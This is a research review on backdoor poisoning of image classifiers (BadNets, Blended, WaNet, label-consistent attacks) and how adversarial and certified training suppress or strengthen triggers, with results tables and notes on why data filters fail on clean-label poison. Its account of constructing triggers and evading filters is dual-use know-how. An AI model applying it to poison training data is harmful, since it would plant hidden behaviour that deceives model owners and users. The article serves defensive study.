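# Adversarial Training and Backdoor Poisoning: When Robust Training Suppresses Triggers and When It Strengthens Them

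## What backdoor poisoning and adversarial training are

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model through its training and that appears only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor may sort ordinary photographs about as well as any other classifier, but return a class the attacker chose when a photograph has a small checkerboard in the corner. Researchers developed adversarial training (AT) to address a different problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters very slightly at test time so that a normally trained model gets them wrong. AT trains the model on inputs altered in this way, with their original labels, so that small alterations stop changing the prediction.

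Adversarial training teaches a model to disregard changes to the input, and a trigger is such a change, so adversarial training might also stop backdoors. This would be useful because practitioners gather images and labels from websites without careful checking, as Gao, Wu and colleagues note in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). Unlike most other defences, adversarial training needs neither a set of images known to be clean nor a way to pick out the poisoned ones.

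### Planting a backdoor

The best-known example of the attack is the street-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow Post-it note on it. The attack's steps are easier to follow on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class.

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify pictures as "bird", the target class. The attacker picks 75 training images at random, most of which show something other than a bird. On each one, the attacker overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels in a corner with a black-and-white pattern and changes the label to "bird". The training set has 50,000 images, so the poisoning rate (the altered share of the set) is 0.15%. The victim then trains a network in the ordinary way, which reduces the error on every image,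 including the altered ones. Because those 75 images share the corner pattern rather than any birdlike features, the network learns to associate the pattern with the label. At test time, it still classifies a photograph of a truck as "truck", but classifies the same photograph as "bird" when the pattern is added to its corner. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced this attack, known as BadNets, on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that 75 images were enough.

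Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who outsources training and gets back a finished model, so their attacker could change anything about the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data and can only add some examples to the training set. About 50 such examples in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 images were enough to create a working backdoor. Adversarial training can serve as a defence during training only in the second case, where the attacker supplies data and the defender trains the model.

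### Dirty labels and clean labels

The CIFAR-10 example is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker stamps the trigger on images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who looks at the data can see that a truck labelled "bird" is wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the 50,000 training images by how badly their labels fitted. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits.

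In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, here real birds, and leaves the labels alone. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) still sorts backdoor attacks by one distinction, whether the attacker changes the labels. Clean-label poisoning also caps the poisoning rate at the target class's share of the training set, which is easy to miss when comparing numbers between papers. Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the training set, so a clean-label rate of 5% puts the trigger on half of the bird images.

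Clean-label poisoning barely works under ordinary training if the attacker only adds a trigger to correctly labeled images. A network can classify a picture of a bird by the bird, so learning the pattern in the corner adds little. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. They therefore developed the label-consistent attack (LC, or CLB in some papers), in which the attacker uses a separate model to perturb each bird picture before adding the trigger. The picture still looks like a bird to a person but is hard for a network to classify, so the network relies on the trigger instead. Consistent with this, the network's error throughout training was low on the poisoned images but high on the same images without the trigger. LC triggers are often placed in all four corners because the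 random crops and flips of ordinary training can remove or move a single one.

### Patch triggers and whole-image triggers

Researchers also distinguish between patch triggers, which change a few pixels strongly, and whole-image triggers, which change most pixels slightly.

BadNets is the plainest patch attack. With $x$ the clean image, $t$ the pattern and $m$ a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is

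$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. LC uses the same kind of patch. In the Trojan attack, as Gao and colleagues describe it in the 2023 journal version of their paper, the attacker lacks the original training data and starts from a trained model. The attacker works backwards from neurons inside the model to a patch that activates them, then retrains the model on outside data carrying that patch. The input-aware attack (IAB) also overwrites part of the image, but a second network generates a different pattern for each image, so that there is no single patch to look for.

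Among whole-image attacks the simplest is Blended, which Chen and colleagues introduced. It lays a second picture faintly over the first:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t.$$

Here $t$ is a full-size picture, usually a Hello Kitty cartoon or a square of random noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how visible it is. An attacker can use a small α in the poisoned data, which someone might inspect, and a larger one at test time. SIN adds a faint sinusoidal signal, which looks like soft stripes across the image.

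WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it. The attack lays a coarse grid over the image (4×4 points in their experiments), draws a random displacement for each grid point, interpolates these smoothly to every pixel and shifts the pixels accordingly. Every poisoned image gets the same warp. Nguyen and Tran found that networks could learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, so they also trained on images with perturbed versions of the warp and correct labels. In the original attack, as in that of Gu and colleagues, the attacker controls the training. The sample-specific attack SSBA uses an encoder network to hide a short string in each image as faint noise, so the trigger covers the whole image and differs from one image to the next.

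### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the loss ℓ, a measure of error, small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst nearby version of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

The perturbation set $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ contains the altered versions of image $x_i$ allowed during training. Two choices are standard. The L∞ set contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a budget ε. The L2 set limits the square root of the summed squared differences, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same L2 size as a small change to many. Other sets are possible, such as one that allows small movements of pixels without changing their brightness.

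Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into this min-max form and gave the usual way of solving the inner part, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the set around the image and takes several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

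The step size is η, and Π pulls the result back into the set whenever a step leaves it. Training then updates the network's parameters on the final $x^t$ with the original label $y$, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, since the loss is a very uneven function of the image, but experiments suggest it comes close. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Training with a method that takes a single large step needs less computation, but it worked badly at the larger budgets they tried because the networks overfitted to that one kind of perturbation and remained vulnerable to PGD.

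The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. Mądry and colleagues used that budget with seven PGD steps of 2 levels each. This adds seven passes through the network to every update and also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. These figures are from 2017, but some drop of this kind is typical of the method.

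A low adversarial loss guarantees robustness only within the perturbation set, which weakens the simple argument for adversarial training as a backdoor defence, because triggers can fall outside that set. A checkerboard patch can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, far beyond a budget of 8. A Blended trigger with α = 0.1 changes each value by $\alpha(t-x)$, or at most about 25 levels, which is much closer to the budget but can still exceed it. A second problem is that the formula uses whatever label each training image has, so adversarial training holds the prediction steady at that label around the image. If a truck with a checkerboard is labelled "bird", adversarial training holds the prediction at "bird" for nearby images too.

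### Measuring a backdoor

Experiments in this area report up to three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after an adversary, usually PGD, has perturbed each test image within a stated budget; for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues it was 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the backdoor. Turner and colleagues define it, with $T$ as the operation that applies the trigger, as

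$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big],$$

the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The condition on the right keeps real birds out of the count. Without it, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

Even when the attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on images outside the target class, a model without a backdoor does not score exactly zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes. If the target class is "bird", a classifier that is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes will label about 2% of the non-birds "bird", with or without the trigger. Adversarially trained networks are often about that accurate, so an ASR of 2% or 3% in such a network is weak evidence of a remaining backdoor.

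High clean accuracy is almost no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor, because the test images don't contain the trigger. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. High robust accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because the adversary starts from a clean test image and can change each pixel by only a few levels, which is not enough to draw a checkerboard trigger. A model can therefore be accurate on every clean image, and on every small perturbation of one, and still classify images as "bird" whenever the trigger appears.

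### Two opposed answers

In 2017, Gu and colleagues expected that backdoors would remain possible even if adversarial examples were fixed, because neural networks are designed to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) went further in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. From experiments on three image datasets, they concluded that adversarial training makes a network more vulnerable to backdoors, and that increasing robustness to either attack reduces robustness to the other.

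Gao and colleagues disputed this in 2022. They argued that the outcome depends on the type and budget of the perturbation used in training, and that adversarial training does work as a defence when both are chosen suitably. They called the earlier findings incomplete for leaving out the effect of the budget. In the journal version, they added that Weng and colleagues had concentrated on L∞ training against patch triggers.

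## Patch triggers grow stronger under adversarial training

The claim that adversarial training makes backdoors worse rests mainly on experiments that Weng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2020. They trained the same network twice on the same poisoned images, once with adversarial training and once without. The trigger worked more often against the adversarially trained network on all three datasets they tried.

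### The main experiment

Weng and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, and a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). ResNets are a standard family of image classifiers. For adversarial training, they used PGD with an L∞ budget. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the budget was 0.3 for MNIST, with ten steps of 0.05, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five steps of 2/255.

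The clean-label attack placed a pattern in the bottom-right corner of each poisoned image, covering 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet. It omitted the extra perturbations of the label-consistent attack so that they could not interfere with the adversarial training. This made it weaker than the label-consistent attack.

Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or half of the target class. One of their NeurIPS reviewers called this "not very realistic" and asked what 5% could mean on ImageNet, where a single class holds only about a thousandth of the images. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains this.

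| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The drop in clean accuracy can't explain the rise in ASR, since ordinary mistakes would account for only about 2% on CIFAR-10 and even less on ImageNet, where they spread over 999 wrong classes. The ImageNet result is the most striking of the three because the model had barely learned the trigger under ordinary training.

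### Smaller, rarer and less visible triggers

Weng and colleagues then made the attack harder to notice, changing one thing at a time. They replaced the patch with a watermark, or with a "channel" trigger that sets the blue component to zero in one region of the image. They shrank the patch, down to a single pixel on the two small datasets. They poisoned fewer images, and placed the patch in a random corner of each image. Each cell below gives the ASR after ordinary training and then after adversarial training.

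| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch, 5% poisoned | 17.2% → 67.2% | 64.1% → 99.9% | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| Watermark | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
| Blue channel set to zero | not applicable | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |
| Smallest patch (1×1; 7×7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Original patch, 1% poisoned | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
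| Original patch, random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |

Adversarial training raises ASR in every cell that has a result. The 1% poisoning row probably matters most to a real attacker, who may only be able to supply a few images. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images gave an ASR of 88.9% under adversarial training, while 2,500 gave only 64.1% under ordinary training. The other two datasets show the same ordering, so adversarial training more than made up for a fivefold cut in poisoned images. The 1% result also answers part of the reviewer's complaint, since 500 images are a tenth of the target class, not half.

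Random placement halved the ASR on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training but lowered it by less than five points under adversarial training. The smallest rise in the table is for the watermark on CIFAR-10, which models already learned well under ordinary training.

Adversarial training also strengthened the channel trigger, which Weng and colleagues describe as non-robust. This fits poorly with their preferred explanation, that adversarial training pushes a network towards robust features and a patch supplies one.

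### Other budgets, norms and network sizes

In the supplement, Weng and colleagues replaced the L∞ budget with an L2 budget. ASR stayed at 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and was 54.1% on ImageNet. They also doubled the number of filters in every layer. With these wider networks, ASR without adversarial training was 52.6% on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% on ImageNet, and adversarial training still raised it to 99.8% and 68.5%. The smaller networks' limited capacity therefore doesn't seem to cause the increase.

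Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step where PGD takes several, produced smaller rises: from 17.2% to 44.7% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 18.8% on ImageNet. Single-step training usually gives weaker protection against adversarial examples, so a smaller side effect fits the idea of a trade-off, although three comparisons are too few to establish it.

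It is less clear whether the backdoor grows steadily stronger as robustness increases. On MNIST, ASR was 37.7% with a budget of 0.15 and 67.2% with a budget of 0.3, both with ten PGD steps, but it fell to 57.7% with twenty steps at the larger budget. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 99.9% or 100% at every PGD setting, including a budget of 16 levels, so those results can't show a trend. Weng and colleagues warn against comparing the settings with one another, because a larger budget or more steps does not always produce a more robust network. The published experiments mostly compare a network with no robustness to one with a lot. A second NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Weng and colleagues objected to this gap and asked for a curve that included partly robust models, with robust accuracies of, for example, 10%, 20% and 30%.

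Gao and colleagues later partly replicated this result and tested more L∞ budgets. They used a different network, ResNet-18, and poisoned only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, again with clean labels and a 3×3 checkerboard. ASR rose with the budget, reached 100% at 12/255, and fell at larger budgets.

### Two other robustness methods

Weng and colleagues tested two further defences against adversarial examples, each alone and combined with adversarial training. Lipschitz regularisation penalises a network whose output changes steeply with its input. Denoising layers smooth the network's internal feature maps, where small perturbations tend to show up as noise. Neither defence gave meaningful robustness alone. Robust accuracy stayed at 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and denoising layers reached 0.1% on ImageNet.

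Both methods mostly reproduced the earlier result when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 99.5% with Lipschitz regularisation and 100% with denoising layers. On ImageNet, ASR was 68% with denoising layers, but Lipschitz regularisation needed too much memory for the dataset's 1,000 classes. Weng and colleagues take these figures as more evidence for the trade-off.

Two of the results don't fit that reading well. On CIFAR-10, denoising layers alone raised ASR from 64.1% to 99.6% without making the network more robust to adversarial examples. On MNIST, denoising layers with adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 90.6% and an ASR of only 20.8%, close to the 17.2% of ordinary training. Plain adversarial training gave only slightly higher robust accuracy, but its ASR was 67.2%. The MNIST result should not have been possible if increasing one kind of robustness necessarily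 reduced the other. The experiments support a strong tendency toward this trade-off, but the design of the network can alter it a great deal.

### Certified training shows the same rise

Certified training replaces PGD's search with a calculated bound that covers every perturbation in the set. Weng and colleagues tested one such method, interval bound propagation (IBP), to see whether a mathematical guarantee changed the outcome.

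IBP starts with a range for every pixel, from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$, and works out the range of values that each unit in the network could take. For a layer that multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds $b$, an input range with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ becomes

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Activation functions that never decrease can be applied directly to both ends of the range. Repeating this through the network gives a lowest score $\underline{z}_k$ and a highest score $\overline{z}_k$ for each class $k$. A test image with correct class $y$ has a certificate if

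$$\underline{z}_y > \overline{z}_k \quad \text{for every } k \neq y,$$

since no image in the set can then receive a different prediction. Training reduces the loss calculated from these worst-case scores. The ranges grow looser with every layer, which is why IBP does not scale to the deep ResNets of the main experiment, and Weng and colleagues used the network and settings of the original IBP work for this test.

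| Dataset and poisoning rate | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | ordinary | 99.4% | none | 36.3% |
| MNIST, 5% | IBP | 97.5% | 84.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | ordinary | 87.9% | none | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | IBP | 47.7% | 24.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | ordinary | 88.7% | none | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | IBP | 50.8% | 25.8% | 100% |

The MNIST network had a certificate for 84.1% of the test images, yet the trigger succeeded on 92.4% of those outside the target class. At least about three-quarters of the non-target images must therefore have had a certificate and still changed to the target class when the trigger was added.

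A certified model can still have a backdoor because the certificate covers only changes of up to ε per pixel. ε was 0.4 here, and a patch that turns a black pixel white changes it by 1, so the triggered image lies outside the certified range. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the training data. A guarantee against backdoors would need to limit the effect of poisoned training examples, or at least cover changes as large as the trigger.

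### Why two data filters failed

A defender who wants adversarial robustness could try to remove the poisoned images before training. Weng and colleagues tested two such filters. Both assume that a triggered image activates different units inside a network than an ordinary image with the same label. The spectral-signatures filter reduces the activations of each image labelled as the target class to a short signature and removes the images whose signatures lie furthest from the average. Activation clustering divides the same images into two groups by their activations and removes the suspicious group.

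Weng and colleagues assisted both filters. They gave the first the identity of the target class, and for the second they used knowledge of which images were poisoned to remove whichever group held more poison. They then compared dirty-label poisoning under ordinary training with clean-label poisoning under adversarial training. In the table, the detection rate is the poisoned share of the images that the filter removed. The second entry in each cell gives the ASR before and after filtering, from the paper's supplement.

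| Dataset and filter | Dirty labels, ordinary training | Clean labels, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, spectral signatures | 81.6%; 100% → 98.9% | 50.1%; 99.9% → 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, activation clustering | 100%; 100% → 0.7% | 48.2%; 99.9% → 97.5% |
| ImageNet, spectral signatures | 100%; 98.1% → 0.1% | 50.5%; 65.4% → 58.7% |
| ImageNet, activation clustering | 100%; 98.1% → 0.1% | 47.8%; 65.4% → 11.9% |

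In the clean-label case, the two filters did no better than guessing. Half of the target class on CIFAR-10 was poisoned, so removing its images at random would also give a detection rate near 50%. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, a tenth of the class carried the trigger, and the filters detected 10.6% and 9.6% of the poisoned images. With 0.5% poisoned, chance was 5%, and they detected 5.2% and 5.0%. The ImageNet figures are similar, which suggests that "5%" meant about half of the target class there as well.

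A filter that does no better than chance leaves most of the poisoned images in the data unless it also discards most of the class. Adversarial training makes the poisoned images that remain more dangerous, because 500 of them were enough for an attack success rate of 88.9% on CIFAR-10. The one apparent success, activation clustering on ImageNet, seems to come from discarding too many clean images. The adversarially trained network recognised 38% of clean target-class images without the filter and only 8% with it, so it rarely predicted that class for any image.

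Clean labels offer a simple explanation for the failure. In dirty-label poisoning, a poisoned image labeled "bird" may show a truck, so both the truck and the trigger make its activations differ from those of real bird images. In clean-label poisoning, the image shows a bird with a small mark in the corner, and Weng and colleagues found that the activations of such images were very close to those of unaltered ones.

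Adversarial training may contribute to the filters' failure on clean-label poison, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of the labels. It tested only clean labels with adversarial training and dirty labels with ordinary training, so the filters might fail on clean-label poison however the network is trained. Even with dirty labels and ordinary training, spectral signatures left the ASR at 98.9% on CIFAR-10. When only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, both filters did about as badly on dirty labels as on clean ones. A third defence, which reconstructs the trigger from the finished network, worked better after adversarial training.

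### Dirty labels leave no room for a rise

The main limit on all these results is the type of poisoning. Weng and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training only on clean-label attacks, which models often learn poorly under ordinary training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still reports ASRs of only 48.18% and 1.78% for two clean-label attacks with a tenth of the target class poisoned, and it raises the share to half to get attacks worth defending against.

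*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) notes that relabelling in dirty-label attacks, by contrast, forces a strong association between the trigger and the target class and typically gives a high ASR. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, three dirty-label patches reached between 98.5% and 100% on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training, with 1% of the images poisoned. The dirty-label patches that Weng and colleagues used to test the filters reached 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet. When ASR is already that high, adversarial training can't raise it noticeably, even if the network learns the trigger more readily. A fair test would lower the dirty-label poisoning rate until ordinary training only partly learned the trigger, and then check whether adversarial training learned it from fewer images.

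Clean-label attacks can also reach the ceiling under ordinary training. With 5% clean-label poisoning on CIFAR-10, attack success after ordinary training was 99.9% in the IBP experiment, compared with 64.1% for the ResNet-32 in the main experiment. Weng and colleagues therefore lowered the poisoning rate to 0.5%. The gap also shows how much the size of the rise in attack success depends on the network and training settings.

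A NeurIPS reviewer asked Weng and colleagues whether a dirty-label attack does better or worse under robust training, but the final paper has no such experiment. A later thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), reports that adversarial training suppressed a backdoor, contrary to the clean-label findings. The backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training, at each level of poisoning tested, and at most 5% of the time after PGD training. With 5% of the training data corrupted (α = 0.05), the PGD-trained network's training error was 7%, compared with 2% without poisoning. The increase matches the corrupted share, which suggests that the poisoned examples had wrong labels and that the network never learned them.

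The NeurIPS meta-review of Weng and colleagues' paper recommended claiming that robust models rely on different features, and so tend to pick up triggers consistent with the class, rather than claiming a general trade-off. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, but the broader one has persisted. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical work on watermarks and adversarial defences, cites Weng and colleagues and four other papers for the observation that models made robust to some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

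### Federated training

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data, and a central server combines their updates. An attacker who controls some of the devices can alter both their data and their updates. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, a model in this setting that is vulnerable to adversarial examples is also vulnerable to backdoors. The theorem does not imply that a robust model is safe from backdoors, so it is consistent with a trade-off between adversarial robustness and backdoor resistance. It also involves no test of adversarial training.

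Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied an attack on federated adversarial training with a different aim. Malicious devices try to remove the shared model's robustness, so that ordinary adversarial examples work again. A few devices retrain the robust model on perturbed images with wrong labels, then scale up their updates so that the result replaces the server's model. In a simpler version, where a single attacker already had a non-robust model to send, accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 42.7% to 0.4% on one dataset, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. These figures show that an attacker with access to the updates can remove the robustness gained from adversarial training, and that accuracy on unaltered images would not reveal the loss. Kim and colleagues call this a backdoor,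 but it needs no trigger, so the results don't show whether federated adversarial training strengthens a patch.

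## Whole-image triggers are suppressed, and what sets the boundary

Adversarial training suppresses most triggers that change the whole image slightly. Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, using a faint Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The attack succeeded 98.47% of the time after ordinary training, but only 4.56% of the time after adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual budget. Clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 87.17%. Ordinary mistakes at that accuracy would produce an attack success rate of about 1.4%, so a trace of the backdoor may remain, but it would be of little use to an attacker.

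### How the budget changes the outcome

Gao and colleagues trained the same network with L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and L2 budgets from 64/255 to 512/255. The journal version covers three patch attacks (BadNets, LC and Trojan) and three whole-image attacks (Blended, SIN and WaNet). An L∞ budget of 4/255 or an L2 budget of 128/255 was enough to bring Blended's ASR close to zero. WaNet also failed easily, even when training moved pixels instead of changing their values. SIN, which uses faint stripes as its trigger, was harder to suppress, and its ASR fell to about zero only at an L∞ budget of 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 78%.

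The Blended result shows that adversarial training can suppress a trigger that lies outside the perturbation set. At α = 0.1, the Hello Kitty picture could change a colour value by up to 25 levels, while the training perturbations changed each value by at most 4.

Clean-label patches behaved differently. With the checkerboard on 0.5% of the images, ASR peaked at 100% at an L∞ budget of 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, ASR was close to zero, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%. L∞ training therefore removes a patch if the budget is large enough, which is why Gao and colleagues called Weng and colleagues' finding incomplete.

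The correction matters more for theory than for practice. A defender who trains at 16/255 loses roughly 25 points of clean accuracy, while Gao and colleagues removed the same patch at about 85% clean accuracy by training on small movements of pixels. The patch's collapse at 16/255 may also depend on how little poison they used. Weng and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and their patch still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. They poisoned 5% of the images, ten times as many, but they also used a different network.

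Gao and colleagues found the same division between patches and whole-image triggers on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the ImageNet subset they had to use dirty labels for the patch, because the clean-label version had an ASR below 20%.

### Seven attacks at one budget

The difference in outcome between the checkerboard and Blended triggers might come from the labels or the poisoning rate rather than the triggers themselves. The checkerboard experiment used clean labels and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, while the Blended experiment used dirty labels and a rate of 5%.

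Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, largely removed this doubt. They tested plain adversarial training as a baseline for their own defence, which filters the data before adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes), and a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). All training used ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Six of the seven attacks used dirty labels and a poisoning rate of 10%. The seventh, the label-consistent attack (CLB), altered half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet.

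The table gives the ASR after adversarial training. The SIN row comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a poisoning rate of 1%; the other rows are from Zhao and Wressnegger.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | strong patch, the same on every image | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Trojan | strong patch, derived from a trained model | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
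| CLB | strong patch, clean labels | 99.97% | 69.6% | 97.7% |
| IAB | strong pattern, different on each image | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Blended | faint picture (faint noise on Tiny-ImageNet) | 3.4% | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| SSBA | faint noise, different on each image | 7.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| WaNet | smooth warp | 3.6% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| SIN | faint stripes | about 0%, at 12/255 | not tested | not tested |

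Across six attacks with the labels and poisoning rate held constant, the outcome still depended on the trigger. BadNets, Trojan and IAB worked almost every time on all three datasets, while the three faint triggers mostly failed. The faint triggers do work under ordinary training. Zhao and Wressnegger's filter removed 10% to 14% of the CIFAR-10 data but left the faint trigger in at least a tenth of the remaining images, and normal training on those images gave an ASR between 98.6% and 100%.

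The CLB result on GTSRB is the only patch result clearly below the others. Without a result for ordinary training on the same data, it's unclear whether adversarial training weakened this backdoor or strengthened one that was weaker to begin with.

Some of the low ASRs probably reflect weak backdoors and not just ordinary mistakes. On GTSRB, the network trained on Blended poison classified 89% of clean images correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly across classes, they would produce an ASR of only about 0.3%, far below the 13.7% that Zhao and Wressnegger measured. The same calculation for Tiny-ImageNet also gives about 0.3%, so an ASR of 3% or 4% there is stronger evidence of a remaining backdoor than it would be on CIFAR-10. Real errors are not evenly spread, but it is hard to explain a gap of ten times or more by that unevenness.

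Robust accuracy did not reveal the backdoors that remained. On CIFAR-10, it was 46.3% for the network with the BadNets backdoor and 45.3% for a network trained on clean data.

### Strength at each pixel matters more than total size

The table doesn't show that a fixed trigger is easier to learn robustly than one that changes from image to image. IAB uses a different pattern for each image and still worked after adversarial training, whereas Blended uses the same picture throughout and failed. Among the triggers that vary, IAB's strong pattern worked and SSBA's faint noise did not.

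Zhao and Wressnegger describe the boundary in terms of visibility: small perturbations easily disturb a trigger that is hard to see, but not one that is easy to see. This fits their results, as long as visibility means how strongly the trigger changes individual pixels. The total size of the change is a poor guide. A 3×3 patch covers 27 colour values, and if it changes each by half of the full range, its L2 size is

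$$0.5 \times \sqrt{27} \approx 2.6.$$

A whole-image trigger that changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 levels has an L2 size of

$$\tfrac{10}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 2.2.$$

The two triggers are almost equally large by this measure, and both are several times larger than the L2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5) at which adversarial training suppressed Blended. However, only the patch concentrates its change in a few places.

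An attacker can make a Blended trigger more resistant to adversarial training by raising its opacity, but this also makes the trigger easier to see in the training data. Gao and colleagues varied the opacity, α, from 0.05 to 0.2 and trained with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Training almost removed the backdoor at every opacity up to 0.15. At 0.2, where the trigger picture can change a colour value by up to 51 levels, training still greatly lowered the ASR but left more of the backdoor in place.

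Zhao and Wressnegger also varied the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 12/255. Adversarial training began to weaken Blended and WaNet at 2/255 and suppressed them at 8/255, while BadNets and Trojan were still effective at 8/255. Gao and colleagues, who used half as much Blended poison, found that Blended's attack success rate was already close to zero at 4/255.

### Poisoning rate and labels

Even faint triggers are harder to suppress when more of the training set is poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger's filter removes few CIFAR-10 images with faint triggers, so its results for these attacks are close to those of plain adversarial training. With 1%, 10% and 20% of the images poisoned, the ASR was 1.7%, 2.6% and 6.8% for Blended and 1.9%, 3.3% and 14.3% for WaNet. The 14.3% figure comes from an extreme case. WaNet also adds two warped images with correct labels for every poisoned one, so the attacker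 had altered 60% of the training set, and clean accuracy had fallen to 72%.

For patches, the effect of the poisoning rate seems to depend on the labels. Zhao and Wressnegger lowered the rate from 10% to 0.1% and found that adversarial training suppresses dirty-label patches when the rate is low enough. Under ordinary training, BadNets and Trojan still had an ASR of 100% at a rate of 1%.

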